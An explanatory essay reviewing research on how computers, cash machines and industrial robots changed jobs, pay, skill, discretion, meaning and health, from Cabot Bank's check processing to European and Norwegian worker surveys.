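The managers on the two floors chose differently because the remaining tasks were different. Downstairs, one person had probably done everything because passing paper around was slow. Images were easy to pass on, so dividing the work became practical, and the company that sold the equipment recommended it. The American Prospect (2003) described this as a return to "the old tradition of narrowly defined tasks". Upstairs, the problems on an account were connected, so splitting them up caused mistakes. Good service also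 mattered more there, and the vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Still, the result was not inevitable. A Cabot manager told the researchers that other banks had bought check imaging but kept their exceptions clerks specialized.

A few years earlier, insurers had less reason to keep data entry as a separate job once data could move easily, so they merged it with other work. In Cabot's downstairs department, easier data movement instead removed the reason for keeping tasks together. A better computer network doesn't by itself determine whether tasks are combined or separated.

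The upstairs jobs were probably better, but the evidence has gaps. Autor and colleagues interviewed workers and watched them for about ten hours on each floor, but did not survey them about satisfaction or stress. Reported average pay rose 27 percent, from $10.64 an hour to $13.50. The true rise was probably smaller, because the first figure leaves out the fifth of the staff with the most responsibility and the second seems to cover the whole department.

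Managers also began recruiting college graduates for the better jobs, because they found it hard to teach people to see how the problems fitted together. Almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared had belonged to people who had only finished high school. The bank cut the jobs by not replacing people who left, according to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account of the same research. This spared the existing clerks but hurt high school graduates whom the bank would otherwise have hired in later years, and no study of the bank could identify them.

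Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, describe digital technology since about 1970 as mainly helping workers rather than replacing them. That is hard to see at Cabot, where the number of workers needed for a given amount of work fell by 21 percent downstairs and 28 percent upstairs. The growing number of checks kept people employed. The Federal Reserve expected that number to keep rising by 1 percent a year, but Americans turned to cards and electronic payments, and it fell by about two fifths between 2000 and 2009.

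### Cash machines and bank tellers

The bank teller is the usual example of a worker who gained from automation, and the one Vance chose. Most versions of the story go back to James Bessen, the economist who studied the power-loom weavers. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* takes its figures from his 2015 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

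The growth in branches did not quite offset the fall in tellers per branch. For every 100 branches in 1988 there were 143 in 2004, while the average number of tellers in each fell from 20 to 13, so the total fell from 2,000 to 1,859, or 7 percent. Bessen's figures for tellers per branch also look too high. American banks had roughly 550,000 tellers and nearly 80,000 offices in 2004, or about seven tellers per office. His figures may include other branch staff.

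Autor put the national number of bank tellers at about 500,000 in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, a period in which cash machines spread to almost every town. Total employment grew by about 40 percent over the same years, so tellers' share of the workforce fell even though their number rose slightly.

Banks also opened branches because governments loosened limits on branching. Until the 1980s and 1990s, many states restricted how many branches a bank could have, and federal law limited banks' ability to operate across state lines. Governments removed most of these limits while cash machines were spreading, so some of the new branches, and the tellers in them, would have appeared without the machines. Nobody has a clean comparison of banks with and without the machines that would separate the effects of the two.

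Tellers spent less time handing out cash, which Bessen argued made their other tasks more valuable, especially dealing with customers and selling them loans, credit cards and accounts. Whether this work is more interesting depends on how a bank manages it. At Wells Fargo, branch employees had sales quotas so demanding that some opened accounts without customers' permission. By the time regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, it had fired about 5,300 people over the practice. Selling did not make tellers well paid. In 2012 the median teller earned about $12 an hour, compared with nearly $17 for all American workers.

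The number of tellers was already falling when Bessen's article came out. Growth in branches had protected tellers' jobs, but people had begun to bank on their phones and banks were closing branches. By 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, more than a third fewer than in 2010.

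## Which tasks computers left to people, 1970 to 2018

Autor, Levy and Murnane, who studied Cabot Bank, also asked which tasks computers were leaving to people across the American economy. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) starts from the fact that computers follow instructions somebody has written in advance. The Jacquard loom did this in 1801 with patterns punched into cards, and one silk portrait of its inventor took more than 10,000 of them. Computers had become vastly cheaper and faster, but they still needed explicit rules.

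### Rules that nobody can write down

Posting a payment counts as a routine task because it follows explicit rules, while steering a car through city traffic doesn't, because people do it well without being able to explain how. Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, mental or manual, and complement them in solving problems and in complicated communication. For example, a lawyer who can search old cases faster can do better research. They expected computers to have little effect on manual work that isn't routine, such as cleaning.

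Which tasks are left to people depends on what programmers can make computers do at the time. Autor and colleagues classed reading a scrawled check as a human task, though Cabot's software could already read more than half of the check amounts.

Their model treats computers and routine workers as interchangeable, so pay for a unit of routine work falls as fast as the price of computing. Each worker does whichever kind of work pays her more. Suppose a clerk can do 10 units of routine work an hour at $1 each, or 6 units of problem solving at $1.20 each. She does routine work and earns $10 an hour. Cheaper computing then lowers the pay for routine work to 80 cents a unit. If both kinds of work matter equally to production, pay for problem solving rises to $1.50 a unit in the model, because cheap computing makes problem solvers more productive. The clerk switches to problem solving and earns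 $9 an hour, $1 less than before.

The clerk's job has become less routine, which would count as skill upgrading in most studies, but she earns a dollar an hour less than before. A colleague who solved problems all along gets a 25 percent raise. An actual clerk would probably lose more, because workers in the model don't need retraining or time to find a new job.

### How far work shifted

Autor and colleagues measured the shift using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose one scale for each kind of task and ranked all American work in 1960 from 0 to 100 on each, so the average worker scored 50.

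| Kind of task | Scale | Change in the average worker's rank, 1970 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing and communicating | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Analysing | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Routine mental work | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual work | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s, but the trend reversed as computers spread. From the 1970s on, the industries that adopted computers fastest also moved furthest away from routine tasks. There was no such link in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that these industries were continuing an older trend. Still, firms often reorganize at about the same time as they buy computers, as Cabot did, so reorganization may account for some of the change. The economists estimate that the task changes could explain about 60 percent of the growth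 in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

High school graduates and workers with some college also moved into less routine work as their industries computerized. The link between computerization and less routine work was weaker for people who had not finished high school. Autor and colleagues suggested that these workers may have lacked the skills to move to other tasks.

The scales measure routine work only roughly. Surgeons also need finger dexterity, and a laboratory technician who works to exact standards may find the work absorbing, so a lower score for routine work doesn't necessarily mean less boredom.

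### The same job title

Part of the shift happened inside occupations. In 1976 a government careers guide described secretaries who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 the same guide described many who trained new staff and did research on the internet. Autor and colleagues compared the examiners' ratings for 1977 and 1991, and found that occupations where computer use grew fastest gained the most analytical and managerial work and lost the most routine mental work. The sample is not random, because the examiners chose which occupations to rate again partly based on where they expected changes.

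German data provide a better test, because workers themselves reported which activities their jobs involved. In *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, Spitz-Oener (2006) found that West German occupations required more complex skills than in 1979, and that the change was greatest where computers spread fastest. Changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36 percent of the recent rise in workers' education.

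Job advertisements cover a longer period. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, analysed the wording of newspaper ads from 1950 to 2000. They found a larger move away from routine tasks than earlier researchers had, much of it within narrowly defined job titles. According to Equitable Growth's *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure*, most of the shift since the 1960s happened within occupations. The ads came from Boston and New York papers and included too few factory and transport jobs. They also record the skills employers asked for, which may differ from what workers did once hired. A clerk hired for communication skills, for example, may still have had to read from a script on the phone.

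This is the best national evidence that jobs themselves changed in the way the optimists describe. It rules out a change in the mix of jobs as the explanation for the whole shift, but it doesn't show how workers experienced the new tasks.

### More managers and more cleaners

Employment also shifted from factory and clerical work, in the middle of the occupational range, toward both ends. The figures for 12 broad groups of American occupations in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) imply that professionals and managers rose from about 29 percent of employment in 1980 to 39 percent in 2018. Factory production fell from 17 percent to 9, and clerical work from 16 to 13. Cleaning, protective, health and personal services together rose from about 9 percent to 14.

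These service jobs paid $9 to $11.50 an hour in 1980, in constant dollars, compared with nearly $16 for production work. In slides for a keynote lecture, Autor (2024) argued that computers pushed middle-skill workers down into food service, cleaning and security while making the expertise of doctors, lawyers and managers more valuable. But imports also cut factory jobs, and an ageing population needs more health aides. The figures don't follow individuals, so they can't show how many former machine operators ended up cleaning offices.

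In these figures, growth at the top was more than twice as large as at the bottom, which favours the optimistic claim. But the service jobs show that work economists call "nonroutine" can still be repetitive. Cleaning a hotel room counts as nonroutine because no program of the period could handle the variety of things guests leave on the floor, yet a cleaner does the same job fifteen times a day.

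### Which task the machine takes

By the 2000s, jobs full of routine tasks had shrunk, as the routine-task account predicted, but pay in some of them had risen sharply, which the account did not explain. Autor and Thompson accounted for the rise with a model in which the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks machines take over and which they leave to people.

The model assumes that anyone with the expertise to do a hard task can also do every easier one. It also assumes that each worker has to do all of an occupation's tasks that machines haven't taken over, so someone who can't do the hardest of them can't do the job. Real jobs often combine tasks in this way. For example, professionals sort their own travel receipts because only they know what each expense was for.

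Suppose 100 people have levels of expertise from 1 to 100, and a job consists of three tasks that need levels 10, 40 and 70. Only the 31 people at level 70 or above can do the job. If a machine takes the two easier tasks, the same 31 people qualify, but they spend all their time on the task that few people can do, and each produces and earns more. If the machine takes the hardest task instead, 61 people qualify. The newcomers bid down the pay, and the original 31 lose their advantage.

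A task can be easy in one job and hard in another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. A program that proofreads could therefore help the professor and undercut the assistant.

In the full model, machines take progressively harder tasks. Pay in an occupation rises while machines are taking its easier tasks, so a worker there has good reason to think automation is good for her. When machines reach the hardest task, pay drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work. Employment jumps at that point as newcomers enter, then drifts down. Output rises throughout, but at every stage some workers lose.

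### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise in thousands of tasks by looking for rare words in the task descriptions. Specialists develop words for things that outsiders seldom discuss. Economists, for example, may say "elasticity" to each other but use plainer words with strangers. A description full of specialist words therefore probably describes specialist work.

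Autor and Thompson used a published guide to word frequency, compiled from 60,000 samples of mostly school and college reading. It scores words by how common they are and how many subjects they appear in. "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" almost a thousand times rarer. They reversed the scale so that rare words scored high, averaged the words in each task, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation. The raw scores made "mop" look like a technical term, so they adjusted the scores of some words that fourth graders know.

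The measure tracks pay. In 1980, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher, enough to move from the middle of the ranking to above about five sixths of occupations, paid about 16 percent more. By 2018 the difference was 31 percent, and about half of that gap remained after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The measure also misranks some occupations. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers score too low because the official descriptions of their work consist of phrases like "prepare plans". Among managers, a higher score goes with lower pay.

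Autor and Thompson then compared task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, which the government had written from scratch. They used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was similar to it, and a 2018 task as new if no 1977 task was similar to it. For file clerks, this method counted running a keypunch as removed and entering data into a computer as new, though a clerk might well have considered them the same task.

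### What happened to pay and jobs

The sample runs from 1980 to 2018 and covers 303 occupations, which make up nearly all American civilian employment. The table gives the estimated differences between occupations in the same broad group.

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise up by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks up by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

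Employment and wages both tended to rise in occupations that gained tasks, as one would expect if there was more work to do. In occupations that came to require more expertise, wages tended to rise but employment tended to fall. Autor and Thompson interpret this as a sign that fewer people were qualified for the work.

In separate estimates for removed and added tasks, removing easy tasks raised pay and removing hard ones lowered it, while adding easy tasks lowered pay and adding hard ones raised it. The estimates of how added tasks affect employment are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. On their own, changes in expertise account for about 3.5 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. The pattern seems real on average, but it is a poor predictor of what happens to any particular job.

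None of this proves that automation was the cause, so Autor and Thompson went back to routine tasks. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify every task as routine or not, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. About half of the tasks in the 1977 descriptions were routine, compared with a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if all the routine tasks were removed. Relative pay rose in occupations where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise, and fell where it predicted a loss.

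This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the prediction uses only what jobs looked like in 1977. The test still assumes that nothing else, such as imports, made the pay of the two groups diverge. It also omits bank tellers, Vance's example, because GPT-4.1 classed every task in their 1977 description as routine, leaving no non-routine tasks to score. Tellers also deal with customers, so the description or the classification probably missed something important.

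The evidence on employment is weaker. In the routine-task test, Autor and Thompson found no clear effect on employment until they dropped four occupations that had nearly collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators, and operators of some kinds of textile machine. They dropped these because the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. That is fair in a test of the model, but a history of what automation did to workers should include them.

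### Bookkeepers, stock clerks and taxi drivers

Software took over bookkeepers' simple arithmetic and filing, leaving them to reconcile accounts that did not add up. But it took over stock clerks' pricing and record-keeping, leaving them to count and shelve goods.

| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
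| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, bookkeepers' pay rose 39 percent while their numbers fell by almost a third. Average pay rose by roughly a fifth to a quarter over the same years, so bookkeepers gained less relative to other workers than the 39 percent suggests. Their combined hourly pay, calculated by multiplying the number of bookkeepers by their hourly pay, fell slightly, from about $21 million to about $20 million.

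It's also unclear why there are fewer bookkeepers. In the example of the 100 people, taking away the easy tasks left the same 31 qualified. In the model, employment in such a job falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a simpler explanation, that each bookkeeper could do more and firms needed only so much bookkeeping. This seems at least as likely, and it is what happened to the five clerks and their ledger.

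The rise in bookkeepers' average pay does not show that any individual bookkeeper got a raise, because the average would go up if the least skilled left, even if nobody's pay changed. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this composition effect from higher pay for those who stayed. They found some evidence of both, but the data were not precise enough to tell them apart.

Taxi drivers' work changed in much the same way as stock clerks'. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explained that drivers once had to know local streets well, but satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), there were about two and a half times as many taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2018 as in 2000, and their pay fell 5 percent relative to other workers'.

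Navigation wasn't the only change, however. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out that cities had limited the number of cabs and required a chauffeur's licence, and that ride-hailing companies such as Uber let people drive without being subject to either rule. A cap on cabs keeps newcomers out even if they know the streets well, so the stock clerks show the effect of automation more clearly. In both occupations, many people got jobs they could not have had before, and those who already had the skill were worse off.

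### The remainder effect

Autor and Thompson expect the remaining work to become less skilled whenever a machine takes the hardest tasks. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) are more hopeful. In *The Remainder Effect*, they argue that automating some tasks makes skill and effort on the remaining ones more valuable, for workers at every level, because one careless person in a mostly automatic process can spoil what the machines have made. They compare this to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed by one failed part.

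Bessen's earlier work on weavers is the model case. A new weaver's hourly output quadrupled over her first year or so. During the nineteenth century the labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98 percent, and about a quarter of that fall came from better work by the weavers.

In a recent study, Bessen and colleagues used online job ads to identify firms that suddenly began hiring many more software developers, a sign of heavy investment in their own systems. They compared these firms' ads before and after the jump with those of other firms. After the jump, the firms asked for more skills of every kind, whether or not the job needed a degree, and offered most groups higher pay for comparable work. There were also signs that the software was replacing people in manual jobs.

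Both accounts could be right. A retailer with good software may want more careful warehouse staff than its rivals do, and pay them more, even while warehouse work in general becomes easier to learn. The studies also differ in what they compare. Autor and Thompson followed occupations over 38 years, while Bessen and colleagues followed firms around a single investment, using job ads, which describe only the jobs a firm is still trying to fill.

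The remainder effect does not necessarily mean that work got better. In this model, workers dislike effort and employers pay more to get it, so some of the extra pay may compensate for harder work. Only surveys of workers could confirm this.

### Who gets the new jobs

Technology also creates new kinds of work, which could make up for the work it takes away. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller studied these new jobs in a 2026 paper, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* They used census records from 1940 and 1950 and surveys from 2011 to 2023 in which people wrote down their own occupations. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers had a kind of job that had appeared since 1970.

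New kinds of jobs pay more than existing ones do for similar workers, though the advantage shrinks as other people learn the skills. The pay advantage is four times larger when the new work comes from technology than when it comes from changing tastes or incomes, as with conference planner, a new job title in 1990.

Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new jobs, and workers aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold them than high school graduates. In 1950, much of the new work was in factories and offices. Recently, most of it has been professional or managerial. New jobs for people without a degree have tended to be in health and personal services, which pay less and are less specialized than the earlier factory and office jobs.

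People sometimes move into new kinds of work where they already live. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. In 1950, people who had lived in those counties before the war were more likely than similar people elsewhere to have new kinds of jobs. But the factories created a burst of extra demand for labour, which a displaced bookkeeper could not count on. Autor and Thompson wrote in their 2026 essay that the factory workers whom automation displaced "rarely became computer programmers".

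### More expert, but more interesting?

This literature doesn't directly show that machines leave people more interesting work. Autor and Thompson measured expertise, and an expert task can be tedious. A bookkeeper who used to alternate between adding columns and hunting for errors may now hunt for errors all day. She is harder to replace and better paid, but she may or may not like the work. The case that automation makes work worse is stronger when the machine takes the hard tasks. In 2013, an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse, where software makes many of the decisions, said that "we are machines, we are robots".

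The official descriptions list tasks but not how much of the week each one takes, so they can't settle the question. Autor and Thompson gave every task in an occupation the same weight. If half of a clerk's tasks disappear, the list doesn't show whether she now spends the freed time with clients or waiting for the computer. It also omits how closely a supervisor watches her and how fast she has to work.

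A single description also has to cover everyone with the same job title. In a survey analysis cited by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Autor and Michael Handel found that people in the same occupation do noticeably different tasks. Cabot's exceptions clerks, for example, would share a description with clerks at banks that kept the work specialized.

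## What workers reported about computers and robots, 1980s to 2024

Since the 1980s, researchers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe have regularly asked workers about the pace, freedom and meaning of their work, aspects that official task descriptions leave out.

### More skill and less say in Britain

The Skills and Employment Survey has questioned British workers eight times since 1986. It measures task discretion by asking how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, averages the four answers. Discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, held steady until 2012 and then fell again. The share of employees with significant discretion dropped from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. The fall after 2012 was steepest in care work, sales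 and the associate professions, and steeper for women than for men.

Green, Davies and colleagues found in the same survey that jobs came to require more skill over those years (*Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?*).

| | Earlier | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that require a degree | 29% (2001) | 46% |
| Workers with a great deal of influence over how they do their tasks | 46% (2001) | 39% |
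| Men who work at high speed at least three quarters of the time | 21% (1992), 44% (2017) | 37% |
| Men who say their work puts their health or safety at risk | 38% (2001) | 21% |

Braverman would have objected that employers ask for diplomas the work doesn't need. That probably explains some of the rise in the first row, but the researchers also asked workers how long their jobs took to learn and what tasks they involved, and those answers also suggest that skill requirements rose. In *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, Davies, Felstead and colleagues also found that fewer workers had skills that didn't match their jobs, which is hard to explain if employers were only inflating their requirements.

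Effort rose from 1992 to 2017, and by 2024 it had dropped back to its 2006 level, still well above that of 1992. Between 2012 and 2017 the share of British workers whose jobs required very high speed most or all of the time rose by four points to 31 percent, according to *Work Intensity in Britain* by Green, Felstead and colleagues. Yet private-sector workers became less likely to say that they put in a lot of effort beyond what the job required. These answers give little support to the essay in Reason, which counted intensity as a gain because people choose it.

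Safety is the clearest improvement. Most of the fall in men's reported risk happened within industries, and less than a quarter came from the decline of dangerous ones. Green and colleagues think better procedures and technology, helped by regulation, were responsible for the fall within industries. Women's reported risk was roughly 22 percent in both 1992 and 2024, and men's has fallen to about that level.

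The survey doesn't record when particular machines arrived, so it can't show how much of these changes came from technology. Henseke, Davies and colleagues report in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that 94 percent of British workers used computers or automated equipment by 2024. But offices and shops were also computerizing between 2001 and 2012, when workers' discretion hardly changed, so computers alone are a poor explanation for its falls before and after. Zhou, Davies and colleagues report in *What Makes Work Meaningful?* that most employees called their work meaningful in 2024, but earlier rounds of the survey didn't include those questions, so there is no long-term trend for meaning.

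### Men and women in the same factory jobs

The American evidence on feelings is weaker, because Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl had only recent ratings. Their finding that women moved towards happier and more meaningful work, and men away from it, depends heavily on factory jobs. Women who operated machines, assembled products or inspected them reported below-average happiness and meaning, while men in the same group reported above-average happiness and meaning, and less stress than other men. Factory work shrank for both, which raised average happiness and meaning for women and lowered them for men.

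Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl suggest several reasons for the difference between men and women. Men and women with the same job title may do different work, or women may do the same work in a worse atmosphere, for instance because of sexual harassment. Women with no more than a high school diploma made most of the gains, while the most educated women moved towards work with less happiness and meaning. Men's loss of meaning was also concentrated among the less educated.

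These trends depend on how feelings are measured. A cheerful person may report being happy in any job, so Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl also compared how people felt at work with how they felt during the rest of their day. By that measure, women's factory jobs ranked among the happiest instead of among the least happy, which reversed the upward trend in women's happiness. Farming ranked as rather meaningless for men instead of very meaningful, and men's work as a whole then appeared to have gained meaning since 1950. This method is also flawed, since people with miserable jobs may be especially glad to get home. The trends in happiness and meaning are too uncertain to support either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of the century.

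### Computers and discretion in Europe

European survey data come closer to a test of how computers affected work. Eurofound, a European Union agency, runs the European Working Conditions Survey and sorts the answers into seven dimensions of job quality, including work intensity, physical environment, and skills and discretion (Eurofound, *Trends in job quality*).

The economists Carlo Menon, Andrea Salvatori and Wouter Zwysen used the survey to study 15 countries between 1995 and 2015. They tracked each occupation in each country over time to see whether discretion and intensity changed more where computer use had grown more. Simply comparing people with and without computers would have wrongly attributed managers' freedom to computers, because managers have always had more freedom than machine operators and also got computers sooner.

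Workers' discretion fared better in the occupations where computer use grew most, and work intensity changed little or not at all. Job quality in the 15 countries got slightly worse over the period, and the economists concluded that this happened despite computers. Their result is an average, so it doesn't rule out offices like the one where Zuboff met the dental-claims clerks. Comparing occupations would also miss a change that reached all of them at once, such as managers everywhere starting to use computers to check on staff, including staff who had no computer.

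### Robots, meaning and autonomy

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that grips or moves objects, for example to weld car bodies or pack boxes. The best study of how robots affected the experience of work is *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023). It combines the European survey for 2010, 2015 and 2021 with counts of robots in 14 industries in 20 countries. For each industry and country, it calculates how many robots per 10,000 workers employers added over four-year periods, the first from 2005 to 2009 and the last from 2016 to 2020.

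They then built four scales from workers' answers. Meaningfulness is the sense that one's work is valuable or has a purpose. Autonomy is whether workers can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. Competence is the sense of having the right skills, solving problems and learning. Relatedness is the feeling that colleagues and managers are supportive.

Simply comparing industries could mislead, because a food company in Italy might buy robots during a boom, when its staff are also rushed and unhappy for other reasons. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used as their instrument the number of robots that the same industry added in the other countries. If a better gripper comes on the market, food companies everywhere will buy more robots, but a boom in Italy should not affect purchases in Sweden. The instrument fails if something hits an industry in every country,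 such as a surge of cheap imports that both pushes companies to automate and makes their workers unhappy. It also does not rule out the possibility that people who care little about meaning are more willing to work in industries with many robots.

| What workers reported | Estimated effect of doubling robotization | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningfulness | −0.9% | Similar across tasks, skill levels, ages and sexes |
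| Autonomy | −1.0% | Concentrated among workers with repetitive tasks, and reversed in 2021 |
| Competence | −0.6% | Less robust, and based on 2010 and 2015 only |
| Relatedness | −0.3% | Less robust |

These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the researchers' choice to set the average of each scale at 50. If they had chosen 100 and kept the same spread, the same effect would be half as many percent. Comparing the effect with the differences between workers is more useful. The 0.9 percent drop is 0.45 points, and the standard deviation is 10 points. That would move a worker from the 50th percentile for meaningfulness to about the 48th, a change too small for an individual to notice.

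Nikolova and colleagues argue that the total effect is still large because robot numbers have grown so quickly. In 2020 the car industry had 629 robots per 10,000 workers and the food industry had 74. They estimate that if food companies caught up, their workers' sense of meaning would drop by 6.8 percent, which they get by multiplying an increase of 750 percent by 0.009. This is probably too high, because their measure of robotization is roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, which at 0.9 percent each gives a drop of less than 3 percent. The calculation also applies an estimate for robots added over four years to the total number in place.

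Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, a summary by the same researchers, has the same problem with its figures. It puts the average worker's loss of meaning between 2005 and 2020 at 3.4 percent, after a 389 percent increase in robots. That means robots doubled a little over twice, which suggests a loss of about 2 percent. Average scores on all the scales changed little within industries over the period, so any such loss was small enough for other changes to offset.

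Robots reduced autonomy for people with repetitive tasks, but the effect was smaller for those with more education. People who worked with computers lost no autonomy, perhaps because some of them program or oversee the robots. Dealing with customers may also have protected workers' autonomy a little. This pattern resembles the routine-task account of who benefits from machines, but the meaning people found in their work declined about equally for everyone. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people may find meaning in the goal of their work more than in the tasks themselves.

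By 2021 the effect on autonomy had turned positive. Workers may have adapted to robots, or the survey may have reached different people. Because of the pandemic, interviewers phoned people that year instead of visiting them, and 54 percent of respondents had a university-level education, compared with about 30 percent before. The evidence on competence is even weaker, because the survey dropped those questions in 2021. It is reasonable to believe that robots made work slightly less meaningful, but whether they also made workers feel less capable is an open question.

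Workers were not asked whether they used a robot, so an accountant at a car company counts as exposed to hundreds of them. The effect on people who work beside the robots could be considerably larger than the average, but the survey data can't show whether it is.

An earlier study of the same survey, by Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer, reached a different result. It compared European regions between 1995 and 2005. According to Nikolova and colleagues, it found that work became more intense where employers installed more robots, but that the robots had no effect on the physical environment or on skills and discretion. The two findings may be compatible, because Antón and his co-authors scored skills and discretion together, and a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. In Britain, Green and colleagues' combined index of autonomy and skill has been flat since 2001, although its two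 parts moved in opposite directions.

### What Norwegian workers expected

Robots may also affect people who have never worked near one. Schwabe and Castellacci (2020), in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, analysed four annual surveys of Norwegian workers from 2016 to 2019, with 10,051 responses in total. Forty percent said yes when asked whether a machine could do some of their current tasks. They call this "fear of replacement", which is a strong term because many people would be glad to have a machine do some of their tasks. However, people who said yes were also more likely to worry about losing their jobs.

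One study used the growth of robots in each region and industry as an instrumental variable to test whether thinking a machine could do some of their tasks made people less satisfied with their jobs. Workers without a degree who thought so were less satisfied. There was no clear effect on graduates, even though they were slightly more likely to think so.

For workers as a whole, the estimated effect of saying yes is a drop of 0.76 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Four fifths of Norwegians were satisfied with their jobs and scores varied little, so this is nearly a standard deviation, which is too large to be explained by a yes to a mild question about tasks. The method assumes that robots affect satisfaction only through this expectation. If robots also made work duller or faster, or if regions with more robots also had other problems, the estimate includes those effects too.

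The effect of the robots themselves is much smaller. A typical difference in exposure to robots between workers raised the chance of a yes by 2.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.02 points in satisfaction (0.026 × 0.76). Norway had only about 1,200 industrial robots in 2017, so most people in the survey had probably never worked with one. The study is better evidence that workers without degrees dislike the prospect of automation than that automation has made their jobs worse.

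### Fewer injuries and worse mental health

Robots took over some of the most dangerous work, and American evidence suggests that workers' physical health improved. Gihleb and others (2022), cited in Nikolova and colleagues' literature review, found that workplace injuries fell in US cities where employers had adopted more robots. Gunadi and Ryu (2021) found that less-skilled people in metropolitan areas with more robots became less likely to report poor health, a disability that limited their work, or having quit a job for health reasons. Robots made no difference to the health of high-skilled workers, who already did less heavy lifting.

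Yet Gihleb and others also found worse mental health and more deaths from drugs and alcohol in the same cities. O'Brien and others (2022) linked robots to more deaths from overdoses and, in some age groups, to more deaths from suicide, homicide, cancer and heart disease. Robots therefore look good for workers in injury records but bad for them in death records.

One likely reason is that the two sets of records cover different people. Workplace injury records cover only people with jobs, while death records and general health surveys also cover displaced workers, their families, and neighbours who never worked in a factory. Estimates of how many jobs each robot eliminated in the United States range from about three, which Schwabe and Castellacci cite, to the 6.2 in the Brookings article. The harm could therefore have come mainly from lost work, while the safety gains went to those who kept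 their jobs. The city-level figures are consistent with this but can't prove it, because they don't show whether the people who died had been displaced.

In Germany, robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but other sectors added enough jobs to make up for the loss. Gihleb and others followed individual German workers and found less physically demanding work and less disability, but no effect on mental health or satisfaction. Abeliansky and Beulmann (2021) used the same long-running survey and found worse mental health, especially among men and people with routine tasks, which they attributed to worry about losing their jobs. They measured robots by the worker's industry, while Gihleb and others used the worker's original occupation. Such results can depend heavily on which workers count as exposed to robots. The improvement in physical safety is the more secure finding.

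### The people who drop out of the survey

Nearly all these surveys cover only people who have jobs, so the average answer can change because of who left, as in the office with five clerks.

Suppose 100 people work in an industry. Twenty have repetitive jobs and score 40 for meaningfulness, and the other 80 score 52.5, so the average is 50. If robots displace ten of the 20 and nobody else's work changes, the average for the remaining 90 people is (10 × 40 + 80 × 52.5) ÷ 90, or 51.1. Meaningfulness appears to have risen by more than a point, over twice the loss that Nikolova and colleagues estimate from a doubling of robotization.

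Nikolova and colleagues adjusted for occupation and education, which removes some of the bias from missing workers who had left. If robots mostly displaced people with dull jobs, the estimate probably somewhat understates the harm to the remaining jobs. If robots displaced craftsmen who had enjoyed their work, the estimate overstates the harm, because those departures would lower average job quality without making any remaining job worse. Results were similar for newcomers and long-serving workers, and the effect was no stronger among people who expected to lose their jobs within six months, but neither check covers people who had already left.

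### When automation improved the job

Survey averages also don't show why one workplace gained while another lost. Barrett and colleagues (2012) studied a hospital pharmacy that installed a drug-dispensing robot, a case Nikolova and colleagues use to explain their results. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. The assistants, who had known where everything belonged on the shelves, now loaded boxes following the robot's instructions. The technicians benefited from the robot's breakdowns because only they were allowed to repair it, even when the assistants knew how.

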